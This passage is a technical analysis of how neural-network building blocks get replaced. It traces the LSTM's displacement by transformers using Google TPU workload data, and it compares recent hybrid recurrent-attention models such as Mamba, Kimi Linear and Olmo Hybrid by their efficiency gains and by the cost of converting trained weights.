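Companies had nevertheless invested in the LSTM. Nvidia added LSTM routines to cuDNN, its library of fast neural-network code, in 2016. Google ran LSTMs on its first tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks that it had used in its data centres since 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported that LSTMs accounted for 29 per cent of TPU use in Google's data centres in July 2016. One of the paper's two LSTM benchmarks came from Google's translation system.

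Much of this investment did not depend on the LSTM. The code that defined each benchmark network was only 100 to 1,500 lines long, within applications of up to millions of lines. The chip's core was a grid of 65,536 multipliers for matrix multiplication, which any neural network can use.

LSTMs used the grid poorly. To run at full speed, the chip had to perform about 1,350 operations for each byte of weights it fetched from memory. The two LSTMs performed 64 and 96 operations per byte, so they could reach at most 5 and 7 per cent of the chip's top speed. Convolutional networks performed well over 1,350 because they apply the same weights at many places in an image. Most chip designers were working on convolutional networks at the time, although these made up only 5 per cent of Google's workload.

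### What Google's chips ran

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares four counts of Google's TPU workload. The February 2020 figures come from *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021). Inference means running a model after training. The last column combines multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, with the recommendation models that Google uses for advertising, search and YouTube.

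| Date | Type of work | Recurrent | Transformer | Convolutional | Perceptrons and recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Inference | 29% | – | 5% | 61% |
| April 2019 | Training and inference | 21% | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| February 2020 | Inference | 29% | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| October 2022 | Training | 2% | 57% | 12% | 24% |

The table's rows cover different types of work, so the recurrent column's fall from 29 to 2 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Only the 2016 and 2020 rows count inference alone, and recurrent networks had a 29 per cent share in both. The 2020 count came more than two and a half years after the transformer paper. By then transformers had a 28 per cent share, while the share of perceptrons and recommenders had fallen by 36 percentage points. If Google was running more chips in 2020 than in 2016, it was also doing more work with recurrent networks.

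By October 2022, recurrent networks had almost disappeared from training on Google's TPU v4 chips, according to a 30-day count. The count would miss any older networks that teams still trained on older hardware. There is no matching count for inference, and recurrent networks may have lasted longer in Google's products, since a team may keep using a trained model until it needs a new one. But Google replaced at least one model often, releasing 43 versions of a recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks.

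Training could switch to the new workload before chips were designed around it. Google began designing TPU v4 two years before OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 made large language models popular, and started using the chip in 2020. By October 2022, large language models made up 31 per cent of its training work. One of them, Google's PaLM, had trained on TPU v4 for 50 days at 57.8 per cent of peak speed.

Jouppi and colleagues credit the chip's flexible, general design. They add that hardware built specially for recurrent networks would have been "of little use" once those networks lost popularity. Google had not built such hardware, so the LSTM's decline cannot show whether specialised chips would have kept it in use longer.

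TPU v4 has one specialised part, which speeds up recommendation models five to seven times and uses about 5 per cent of the chip's area and power. The category that includes those models stayed at about a quarter of the workload from 2019 to 2022. The specialised part may have helped keep that share steady, but Google needed recommendations for its advertising and search businesses anyway.

### How large the transformer's advantage was

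In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers by training both from scratch on the same web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They gave the LSTM a single layer because two-layer versions did worse.

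They then fitted a curve to the best result that each design achieved for a given amount of computation C:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L is the loss, or error in predicting the next token, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a transformer with modern components, so the transformer gained more from each increase in computation. To match the loss of an LSTM that uses computation C, a transformer needs computation proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.72}$. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's therefore grows as $C^{0.28}$, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in C.

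The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets. They calculate that at a typical 2023 budget, even an early type of transformer would need only 1/352 of the computation to match an LSTM.

The last two figures are extrapolated from very small networks and are sensitive to the exponents. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, their estimate of total algorithmic progress up to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, around a central figure of 3,360. Dividing out the other improvements leaves a gain of roughly 50 to 3,700 times from the switch from LSTM to transformer. This range is too wide to support a precise number, but even a 50-fold gain is very large.

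The experimental setup may also have affected the gap. Following an older recipe, the team propagated the LSTM's error signal back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across 128. A longer reach might have helped the LSTM. But 128 tokens is a short text, so the experiment barely tested attention's strength at retrieving distant details. The comparison also counts operations, not time. Because the LSTM works sequentially, each operation took longer on parallel chips, so its practical disadvantage was larger than the operation count suggests.

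Estimates of the transformer's gain, based on published results, vary widely. One calculation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 models, puts it at a factor of about seven, but Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a factor of 60. The lower figure matches what developers could see in 2017. By Vaswani and colleagues' own estimate, their smaller transformer translated English into German better than Google's LSTM system after about a seventh of the training computation.

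At g = 7, the switching rule gives a saving of 86 per cent of future computing costs, so only a very large switching cost could have justified staying with the LSTM. The actual cost was far lower, because switching meant replacing short programs on general-purpose chips. This is good evidence that companies' investment in an established block is not enough to protect it from replacement. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was never as small as 20 or 50 per cent, so the case is weak evidence about challengers with advantages of that size.

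The curves also make it harder to choose between blocks using small experiments. If a new design's advantage grows with scale, a small test will underestimate it, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse than the incumbent except at large scale. A developer could therefore reject a better block even if the small test was fair.

How often this happens is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* classes many past improvements in language-model training as scale-dependent, but Gundlach and colleagues identified only two in their review: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a later change in how developers divided computation between model size and amount of training text. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress reconstructed in the review, measured on a logarithmic scale.

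### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolution computes the output at each position from a small neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Distant parts of the image can affect each other only after many layers. Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google tried a nearly unchanged transformer instead. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token, because attention between single pixels would have taken too much computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, but only 196 squares and about 38,000 pairs of squares.

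*Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, March 2022) reports that the vision transformer classified more than 90 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, the field's standard test. By the start of 2022, a hybrid of convolution and attention ranked first on the test, and purely convolutional networks barely reached the top ten. Neil Houlsby, who helped develop the vision transformer, thought it quite likely that transformers or their derivatives would replace convolutional networks. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin expected future models to use both.

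Other researchers soon found that much of the gap had little to do with attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that scored 76.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 81.3 for Swin, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained ResNet-50 with the methods that had become usual for vision transformers. This raised its score to 78.8 per cent, closing about half of the gap with no change to the network. They then copied several features of transformer design, including a wider neighbourhood and fewer normalisation layers, but kept convolution as the mixer. The final network scored 82.0 per cent, slightly higher than Swin.

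Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result at much larger scale in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and overall the networks matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable computing budgets. Their best model scored 90.4 per cent on ImageNet.

### Better block or better recipe

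These results suggest that earlier comparisons tested a new block trained with new methods against an old block trained with old ones, and that the training methods accounted for much of the difference. They do not show that convolution is the better mixer.

The same could be true of the LSTM. The standard LSTM recipe included dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout from a small LSTM, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the curves.

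Another of their experiments supports the block as the explanation. They trained a transformer with older versions of four parts, including the position signals and the normalisation. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. Later refinements to those parts therefore explain very little of the transformer's steeper improvement with scale. The new block was probably better than the LSTM of the time in language, but the evidence for a better block in vision is weak.

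Gains from separate improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains one at a time. Multiplied together, these implied that their modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. A challenger's lead over a poorly tuned incumbent may likewise shrink once somebody tunes the incumbent.

If the two blocks are about equally good at vision, increasing returns of the kind Arthur described may explain the transformer's spread there. Language researchers had already developed fast attention code and reliable training methods, which vision teams could reuse. A shared block also makes it easier to build one model for several kinds of data. Maithra Raghu, then at Google, told Quanta Magazine that this had been harder when each kind of data had its own specialised model. If so, past investment helped the newer block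 because it came from a neighbouring field.

The TPU counts cannot show how many vision teams replaced convolutional networks. All the transformers in the October 2022 row were language models. BERT, a Google model for analysing text, made up 26 per cent of the workload, and large language models made up 31 per cent. The share for convolutional networks may have fallen because language work grew, even if few vision teams had switched to another block.

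### How the transformer's position differs

The LSTM had been in large commercial use only briefly when its replacement appeared. Google moved its translation service to LSTMs in late 2016, less than a year before the transformer paper. Much more money now depends on transformers. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, the training computation of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to about 4,750-fold between 2017 and 2023. Higher spending increases the reward for finding a more efficient block, as the switching rule shows, but it also makes a failed training run much more expensive.

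The LSTM and the transformer both ran on hardware built for general matrix multiplication, so Google could move from one to the other without discarding its machines. Some companies now design chips specifically for transformers. If another block replaced the transformer, owners of these chips would face the cost of replacing them, which Google avoided, and neither past replacement shows how they would respond.

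More products now depend on each model, too. In 2016 Google's translator and its search ranking used separate networks, and a team could replace one without touching the other. A large language model may serve dozens of products, so a new block with an unexpected weakness could cause trouble in all of them at once. A successful replacement can also improve all of them, which makes thorough testing more worthwhile.

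Testing a replacement for the LSTM was easier because the transformer's advantage was obvious even in tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight graphics processors and three days for their final experiments. Today's challengers claim much smaller gains, which differences in tuning can easily hide, so a developer may have to pay for a far larger experiment before trusting the result.

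## Controlled comparisons of rival blocks

Researchers measure a challenger's advantage by training it and a transformer on the same text, at the same size and with the same settings. The match is never perfect, because a new mixer needs a different number of weights and may work best with different settings. These experiments are still the best evidence about g, the factor by which a challenger reduces the computation needed for the same work. Since 2024 the results have favoured hybrids that keep a few softmax-attention layers, though their lead over the transformer is much smaller than the transformer's lead over the LSTM.

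### Comparisons up to 2024

Many early improvements to the transformer disappeared when other researchers tested them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many published changes in one codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs and found that the best one could change with model size. Both studies predate Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, so they are out of date as a guide to the best challengers, but improvements can still fail to carry over to another codebase, and rankings can still change with model size.

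By early 2024, Mamba had matched or beaten transformers on standard language tasks, but only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, repeated the comparison at NVIDIA with 8-billion-parameter models. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a model using Mamba's faster successor, Mamba-2, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained the transformer and Mamba-2 again on 3.5 trillion.

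The clearest difference was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25 per cent. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 29. After 3.5 trillion, the transformer scored 50.1 and Mamba-2 scored 48.7, while Mamba-2 led on the average of five other tasks by 70.6 to 68.1. Most of the MMLU gap therefore came from Mamba-2 learning more slowly, which more data could fix. A gap remained after the longer training on the phone-book test, in which a model reads a list of names and numbers and then has to give one person's number.

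### Why a fixed-size state loses exact recall

Jelassi and colleagues used a counting argument to prove that recurrent models with a state of any fixed size have a hard limit on copying. Suppose a model has a 16-bit state, which can take 65,536 values, and has to repeat a string of letters after reading it once. Each of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings can have its own state, but there are 456,976 four-letter strings, so many of them must share states. The model gives the same answer for all the strings that share a state, and that answer is right for at most one of them. Even with perfect training, it can copy at most 65,536 of the four-letter strings, or about 14 per cent.

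Real states are much larger. In the models that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares, each recurrent layer has a state of 262,144 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is enough raw storage for about 280,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, since identifying each token takes about 15 bits. Recurrent models fail on much shorter texts because of the way they store and read information. Each of the 16 heads in a Gated DeltaNet layer stores values under keys of 128 numbers, and at most 128 such keys can be perpendicular to one another. Any further key must overlap with earlier ones, so reading one value also returns traces of others. Several heads and layers together can hold more than 128 items, but a long enough phone book will still overload them.

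Softmax attention avoids the problem by storing keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Suppose a transformer is copying the string O G R S U N E and has just written R S. It can find R S in the original, where the next letter is U, and write U. This works for text of any length as long as the model can tell repeated passages apart. Exact recall is therefore a technical reason to keep some softmax attention.

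Only a few attention layers seem necessary. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. They predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast. A version of the hybrid extended to long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, but it did less well on three tests that required answering questions from several documents.

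The hybrid's advantage in quality was smaller in a later experiment. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter hybrid and an equivalent transformer performed comparably after both were trained to follow instructions, including on texts of 131,072 tokens. The main gain was speed, as the Nemotron-H models ran up to three times as fast as open transformers of similar size. Newer recurrent mixers have since replaced Mamba-2 as the strongest alternatives to attention.

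### The Kimi Linear experiment

One of these mixers is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, tested it in one of the most detailed comparisons so far. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet with this rule:

$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

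The state $S$ is again a matrix that stores values under keys, with rows and columns swapped relative to the Gated DeltaNet formula above. First, $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ multiplies each row of the old state by its own number between 0 and 1, so different kinds of information can fade at different speeds. Gated DeltaNet has only one such number per head. The bracket then erases a share $\beta_t$ of what the state holds under key $k_t$, and the last term writes the same share of the new value $v_t$. If $\beta_t$ is 0.8, reading the state with $k_t$ returns 80 per cent of the new value plus 20 per cent of the faded old one.

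The rule uses the same vector, $k_t$, to erase and to write. A more general version could use different vectors, but its kernel ran at about half the speed, so the design partly reflects the limits of existing chips. KDA also lacks the sign flip that Merrill and colleagues added to Gated DeltaNet for state tracking.

Zhang and colleagues first tested recurrent mixers in tiny two-layer models, on tasks such as reversing a random string of up to 2,048 tokens. KDA was the most accurate at every length, and Mamba-2 failed. A better update rule can evidently help a model use a fixed-size state more effectively. The team still considered long-text recall the main weakness of pure recurrent models, so they built a hybrid.

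The hybrid's other mixer is multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that caches compressed keys and values. To choose the mix, the team trained small models with the same amount of computation and measured their perplexity on separate text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| KDA layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
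| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Zhang and colleagues chose a hybrid with three KDA layers for each attention layer. A hybrid with equal numbers of each did almost as well but needs a larger cache, and one with 15 KDA layers per attention layer did worse than attention alone. The researchers also removed the position signals from the attention layers, because KDA already makes the model sensitive to word order.

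For the main experiment, they trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One used MLA in every layer, one mixed MLA with Gated DeltaNet, and one was Kimi Linear. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which it used about 3 billion for any one token. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Attention only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
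| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, advanced science* | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| LiveBench, mixed tasks* | 45.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Average of eight scores on long texts | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

\* After further training to follow instructions.

*Kimi Linear* claims in its abstract a sizeable lead over attention on every task tested, but the paper's own results are more mixed. After instruction training, the Kimi Linear model scored below the attention-only model on LiveBench and EvalPlus, and it also scored lower on three of the eight long-text measures. It won most of the comparisons, and its accuracy rose faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a model learns from whether its answers are correct. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid had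 the same share of attention layers but scored below the attention-only model on long texts, so the choice of recurrent mixer also matters.

Only a quarter of the layers keep a KV cache, so the cache takes up to 75 per cent less memory. The reduction is similar in Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, where each token takes up 27 kilobytes of cache instead of 105, according to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models.

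Kimi Linear's speed advantage grows with the length of the text. It processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the attention-only model, but was 2.9 times as fast at a million tokens. At that length, it generated text 2.2 times as fast when serving one user at a time. The largest speedup, 1.84 milliseconds per token against 11.48 for the attention-only model, comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once.

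### Efficiency in training

To measure efficiency in training, Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, using 0.65 to 1.7 billion parameters per token, and fitted a curve to the loss L of each design:

$$L_{\mathrm{attention}} = 2.3092\,C^{-0.0536}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{Kimi\ Linear}} = 2.2879\,C^{-0.0527}$$

C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The hybrid's estimated advantage is a factor of about 1.16, so attention needed about 16 per cent more computation to reach the same loss.

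Setting the two curves' losses equal gives a g that falls from roughly 1.18 at the smallest budget to 1.14 at the largest. If the curves continued unchanged, the advantage would disappear at about 2,000 times the largest budget. Five model sizes are far too few to support that prediction, because the exponents differ by less than 0.001. But unlike the transformer's lead over the LSTM, the advantage shows no sign of growing with scale in these results.

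Merrill and colleagues found a larger gain with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. This took about ten times as much computation as training Kimi Linear on 1.4 trillion. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer. Both models took about the same time to train on each token, so the percentage savings in computation were similar. They correspond to a g of 1.54 for web-text loss and 1.96 for MMLU.

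These figures are hard to compare with Kimi Linear's because the baselines differ. Merrill and colleagues replaced only Olmo 3's sliding-window layers. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better than Olmo 3, although it would also have needed more computation and memory. The hybrid's lead was also uneven. At the end of the main training phase, it scored 27.0 per cent on mathematics against Olmo 3's 23.3, but 17.1 per cent on programming against Olmo 3's 19.6.

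Some of the hybrid's later gains came partly from how it was trained. In the next training phase, its MMLU-Pro score rose to 43.1 per cent, compared with 36.6 for Olmo 3, but the team had doubled the batch size and merged two separately trained versions of the hybrid, following the procedure for a larger Olmo model. The team also reports a 14.1-point gain over Olmo 3 on a test with 64,000-token texts, but the gain was 6.0 points when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts.

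### Pure recurrent models in 2026

Pure recurrent models have also improved. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several designs at four sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Mamba-3 can rotate its state, which lets it do some of the state tracking that earlier versions could not do. For instance, the layer can determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s by rotating its state 180 degrees for each 1. Mamba-3 solved this task, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

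Another change makes better use of chips when a model generates text. An ordinary Mamba layer performs about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, but an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The stronger version of Mamba-3 turns the state update into a matrix multiplication, which lets it do up to four times as many operations as Mamba-2 in about the same time.

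With 1.5 billion parameters, this version averaged 57.6 per cent on standard language tasks, compared with 55.4 for the transformer, and had a perplexity of 10.24, compared with 10.51. The transformer's perplexity fell from 11.42 to 10.51 as it grew from 880 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so it would probably need about 1.8 billion to reach 10.24. This suggests a g of about 1.2. The true figure for training is lower, because the stronger version's kernels take about twice as long as the basic version's. The basic version reached a perplexity of 10.35, which corresponds to a g of about 1.1.

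Exact recall is still a problem for Mamba-3. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4 per cent, while the basic Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4, and the stronger version 36.3 and 29.3. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five basic Mamba-3 layers beat all three, scoring 58.5 and 65.9. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Mamba's inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, expect people to use recurrent layers mainly in hybrids.

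### Changes outside the mixer

Looped models keep the transformer's layers but use some of them more than once. Running four layers three times takes as much computation as running twelve separate layers but needs only a third of the weights. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fits a scaling law in which a looped model trained with computation C performs like an ordinary transformer trained with C/χ, where χ depends on the looping method. Looping has the same effect as cutting the training budget, so g is less than 1. According to the paper, experiments have not established the law for unlimited depth.

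In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), the benefit of extra loops shrank and sometimes reversed in models with 70 and 100 million parameters. Repeating only the middle layers often worked well when computation was limited, while repeating the whole stack could give better results at 300 and 500 million parameters.

The fair way to test looping depends on which resource is scarce. *SMELT* (2026) runs the middle 6 of a model's 12 layers twice and matches the model to an ordinary transformer within 3 per cent on computation per token, 0.4 per cent on total parameters and 4 per cent on KV cache. In *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (2026), the looped models use as much computation as transformers with 5 and 10 billion parameters but have only about half the weights. If looped and ordinary models performed equally well, looping would still save memory in the second experiment but would have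 no benefit in the first. Looped models still use softmax attention, so their success would not displace it.

Moonshot has also changed the residual connection, which normally gives the outputs of all earlier layers equal weight. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns how much weight to give each earlier layer's output, much as attention weights earlier tokens. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with this change needed 20 per cent less training computation to match an ordinary one, a g of 1.25. This gain is larger than the one Moonshot reported for replacing three-quarters of its attention layers with KDA.

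### Tuning, scale and authorship

Using the same recipe for both designs favours the one it was developed for. Zhang and colleagues searched carefully for the best settings for their attention-only models, then used those settings unchanged for Kimi Linear. They expect that separate tuning would improve the hybrid's curve. Merrill and colleagues likewise took most of their settings from Olmo 3. The resulting values of g may therefore be too low, by an unknown amount. Waleffe and colleagues also used the same settings for Mamba and the transformer, but had first checked in smaller models that similar settings worked best for both.

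Authorship probably biases the results the other way, toward the new mixers. Zhang and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues tested their own mixers, and Dao and Gu co-wrote NVIDIA's study. People who invent a mixer tend to try many versions of it and have less reason to improve the transformer they compare it with. Olmo Hybrid is somewhat more independent evidence because other researchers invented Gated DeltaNet, the mixer it uses. Merrill and colleagues also published their training code and logs.

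Most tests of new mixers are also very small. *Gated DeltaNet-2* compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) carefully compares models that differ only in their mixer, but the largest have 1.5 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid had nearly five times as many parameters and up to 60 times as much training text, but was still small by the standards of the largest developers. A small test can miss a weakness that appears only in long documents or after months of use.

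### The gains as an efficiency advantage

If a challenger reaches the same result with a fraction s less computation, then g = 1/(1 − s). The reported gains in training, with the transformer's original lead for comparison, are:

| Comparison | g in training |
|---|---|
| Mamba-3, basic version, against a transformer | about 1.1 |
| Kimi Linear against attention only | 1.16 |
| Attention Residuals against ordinary residual connections | 1.25 |
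| Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3, at equal loss | 1.54 |
| Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3, at equal MMLU score | 1.96 |
| Transformer against Google's LSTM system in 2017 | about 7 |

No recent design comes close to the 2017 figure, let alone the factor of ten in Leventov's argument. A g of 1.16 would save a developer 14 per cent of its training computation, and a few extra months of work on the new model could easily cancel that saving.

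The case for a hybrid is much stronger when a developer uses a large share of its computation on long texts. Suppose half of its computation goes into training, at Kimi Linear's g of 1.16, and half into serving users. If the texts are short and the hybrid doesn't reduce the computation needed for serving, the overall g is only 1.07. If users mostly generate text at a context of a million tokens and serving is six times as efficient, the overall g is about 1.9.

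"Clear superiority" therefore fairly describes hybrids on very long texts, but not on short ones, where the measured gains are small enough for tuning to affect the comparison. It does not describe pure recurrent models, because even the stronger version of Mamba-3 scored about 13 and 29 points below the transformer on the two extraction tests. The strongest candidate to replace today's transformer is a hybrid that still uses softmax attention in about a quarter of its layers.

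## Experiments that convert trained models to a different block

Leventov expects developers to keep old blocks partly because they can reuse standard parts. The most expensive of these parts to make are a model's trained weights. If weights worked only with their original block, a developer that changed its mixer would have to repeat pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers have tested whether weights can be reused by converting trained models, swapping the mixer and keeping most of the weights. Several converted models came close to the originals on many tests after additional training that was a small fraction of the original amount.

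### How conversion works

Engineers start a conversion by copying the trained model's weights. The feed-forward layers carry over unchanged, and the query, key and value matrices can too, because most recurrent mixers also use them. But a Gated DeltaNet layer also needs weights that control how fast its state fades, how strongly it writes each token and how much of its output it passes on. Softmax attention has no such weights to copy, and a bad starting value can ruin the layer. For example, a state that keeps 90 per cent of its contents at each token has less than 0.003 per cent left after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 99.9 per cent has about 90 per cent left.

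*Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) measures how the original layers spread their attention and sets the new layer's memory span and gates to match. Models that started this way needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens to recover a given level of quality than models that started with only copied weights.

Two stages of training follow in the usual recipe, which *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the converted one the student. In the first stage, each new mixer learns to imitate the attention layer it replaces. Both receive the same input, and training reduces the mean squared difference between their outputs:

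$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(O_{\mathrm{full}},\, O_{\mathrm{linear}})$$

Each new layer depends only on its own teacher layer, so the method in *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) trains them all in parallel. Small errors can add up once the new layers feed into one another, so the second stage fine-tunes the whole student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 30, the student learns both numbers, which is more information than the single word that came next in the text.

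Most conversions keep a few attention layers, and the choice of layers matters. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) keeps the layers that most reduce the gap between the student's and the teacher's predictions. *LT2* (2026) applies a similar method to Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer, and keeps six softmax-attention layers, a quarter of the total. The conversion used 100 million tokens in the first stage and 600 million in the second, while pre-training now commonly uses trillions.

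Jungo Kasai and colleagues fine-tuned transformers into recurrent networks in 2021, and *Mamba in the Llama*, MOHAWK and LoLCATs applied this approach to newer language models in 2024. Much of the later work is on reducing the number of tokens needed for conversion or improving the choice of which original layers to keep.

After pre-training, developers post-train a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. According to *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), converting a model on ordinary web text may weaken what it learned in post-training, and all existing methods for converting models to hybrids share this shortcoming. A developer may therefore have to repeat some post-training, which the token counts above don't include.

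### Brumby-14B

The company Manifest AI went further. It started from the weights of Qwen3-14B-Base, a transformer from Alibaba's Qwen team, and replaced every attention layer with a recurrent mixer called power retention. The resulting model's card, *Brumby-14b-base*, lists a training budget of $4,000.

The company expected the old weights to be a good starting point because power retention is mathematically close to attention. In softmax attention, the weight on an earlier token depends on the exponential of the dot product q·k. Power retention replaces the exponential with a power, which in Brumby is the square. The square (q·k)² equals the dot product of two longer vectors, one made of all products of two entries of q and the other made the same way from k. A layer can therefore store values under these longer keys in a state of fixed size. Squaring also reduces interference between stored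 items, since an overlap of 0.1 between two keys of length 1 becomes 0.01. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the underlying layer as power attention, with a state whose size designers can set independently of the number of parameters.

The stated cost is believable. Training took 60 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1,920 chip-hours, which works out at $2.08 per chip-hour. That leaves nothing for salaries, earlier experiments or writing kernels, so the figure describes one successful training run. The claim that Brumby is "competitive with state-of-the-art models" is harder to accept. These are the company's own scores, in per cent:

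| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Brumby-14B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | 94 | 89 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 81 | 77 |
| MMLU | 78 | 71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55 | 36 |
| MBPP, programming | 75 | 57 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84 | 88 |
| GSM8K Platinum, a corrected version | 88 | 87 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 54 | 62 |

Brumby lost on six of the eight tests, by 19 points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on programming. Its gains in mathematics may have come from the new training data, which followed the mixture for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano. The model card doesn't include a fair control, which would be Qwen3-14B trained for equally long on the same data with its attention layers intact. The tests also use short texts, so they provide little evidence about long-range recall, where recurrent models are weakest. Manifest AI has published the weights and the command for repeating the tests,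 so outsiders can check the scores.

The model card compares the $4,000 with about $200,000 for training a model of this size from scratch. That figure is far too low for the model Manifest AI actually started from. According to Featherless AI's *Qwen3-14B-Base* (2025), a hosting company's page about the model, Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

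$$6 \times 14.8\times10^{9} \times 36\times10^{12} \approx 3.2\times10^{24}$$

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At 46.2 per cent of that speed, the share Google achieved with PaLM, not counting repeated calculations, the original training would take about 1.9 million chip-hours and cost about $4 million at Manifest AI's hourly rate. The conversion therefore cost about a tenth of 1 per cent as much as the original training. It was this cheap because it started from a model the Qwen team had already paid to train.

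### MiniMax's two attempts

The Chinese developer MiniMax tried what looks like a much smaller change, and it failed. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of pre-training for MiniMax's M2 model, writes that his team restricted part of a model's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens and then continued pre-training it. They tried mixing windowed and full attention across layers, and also within each layer. Sun reports, without giving scores, that both versions performed noticeably worse as texts got longer, which he considered unacceptable for AI agents.

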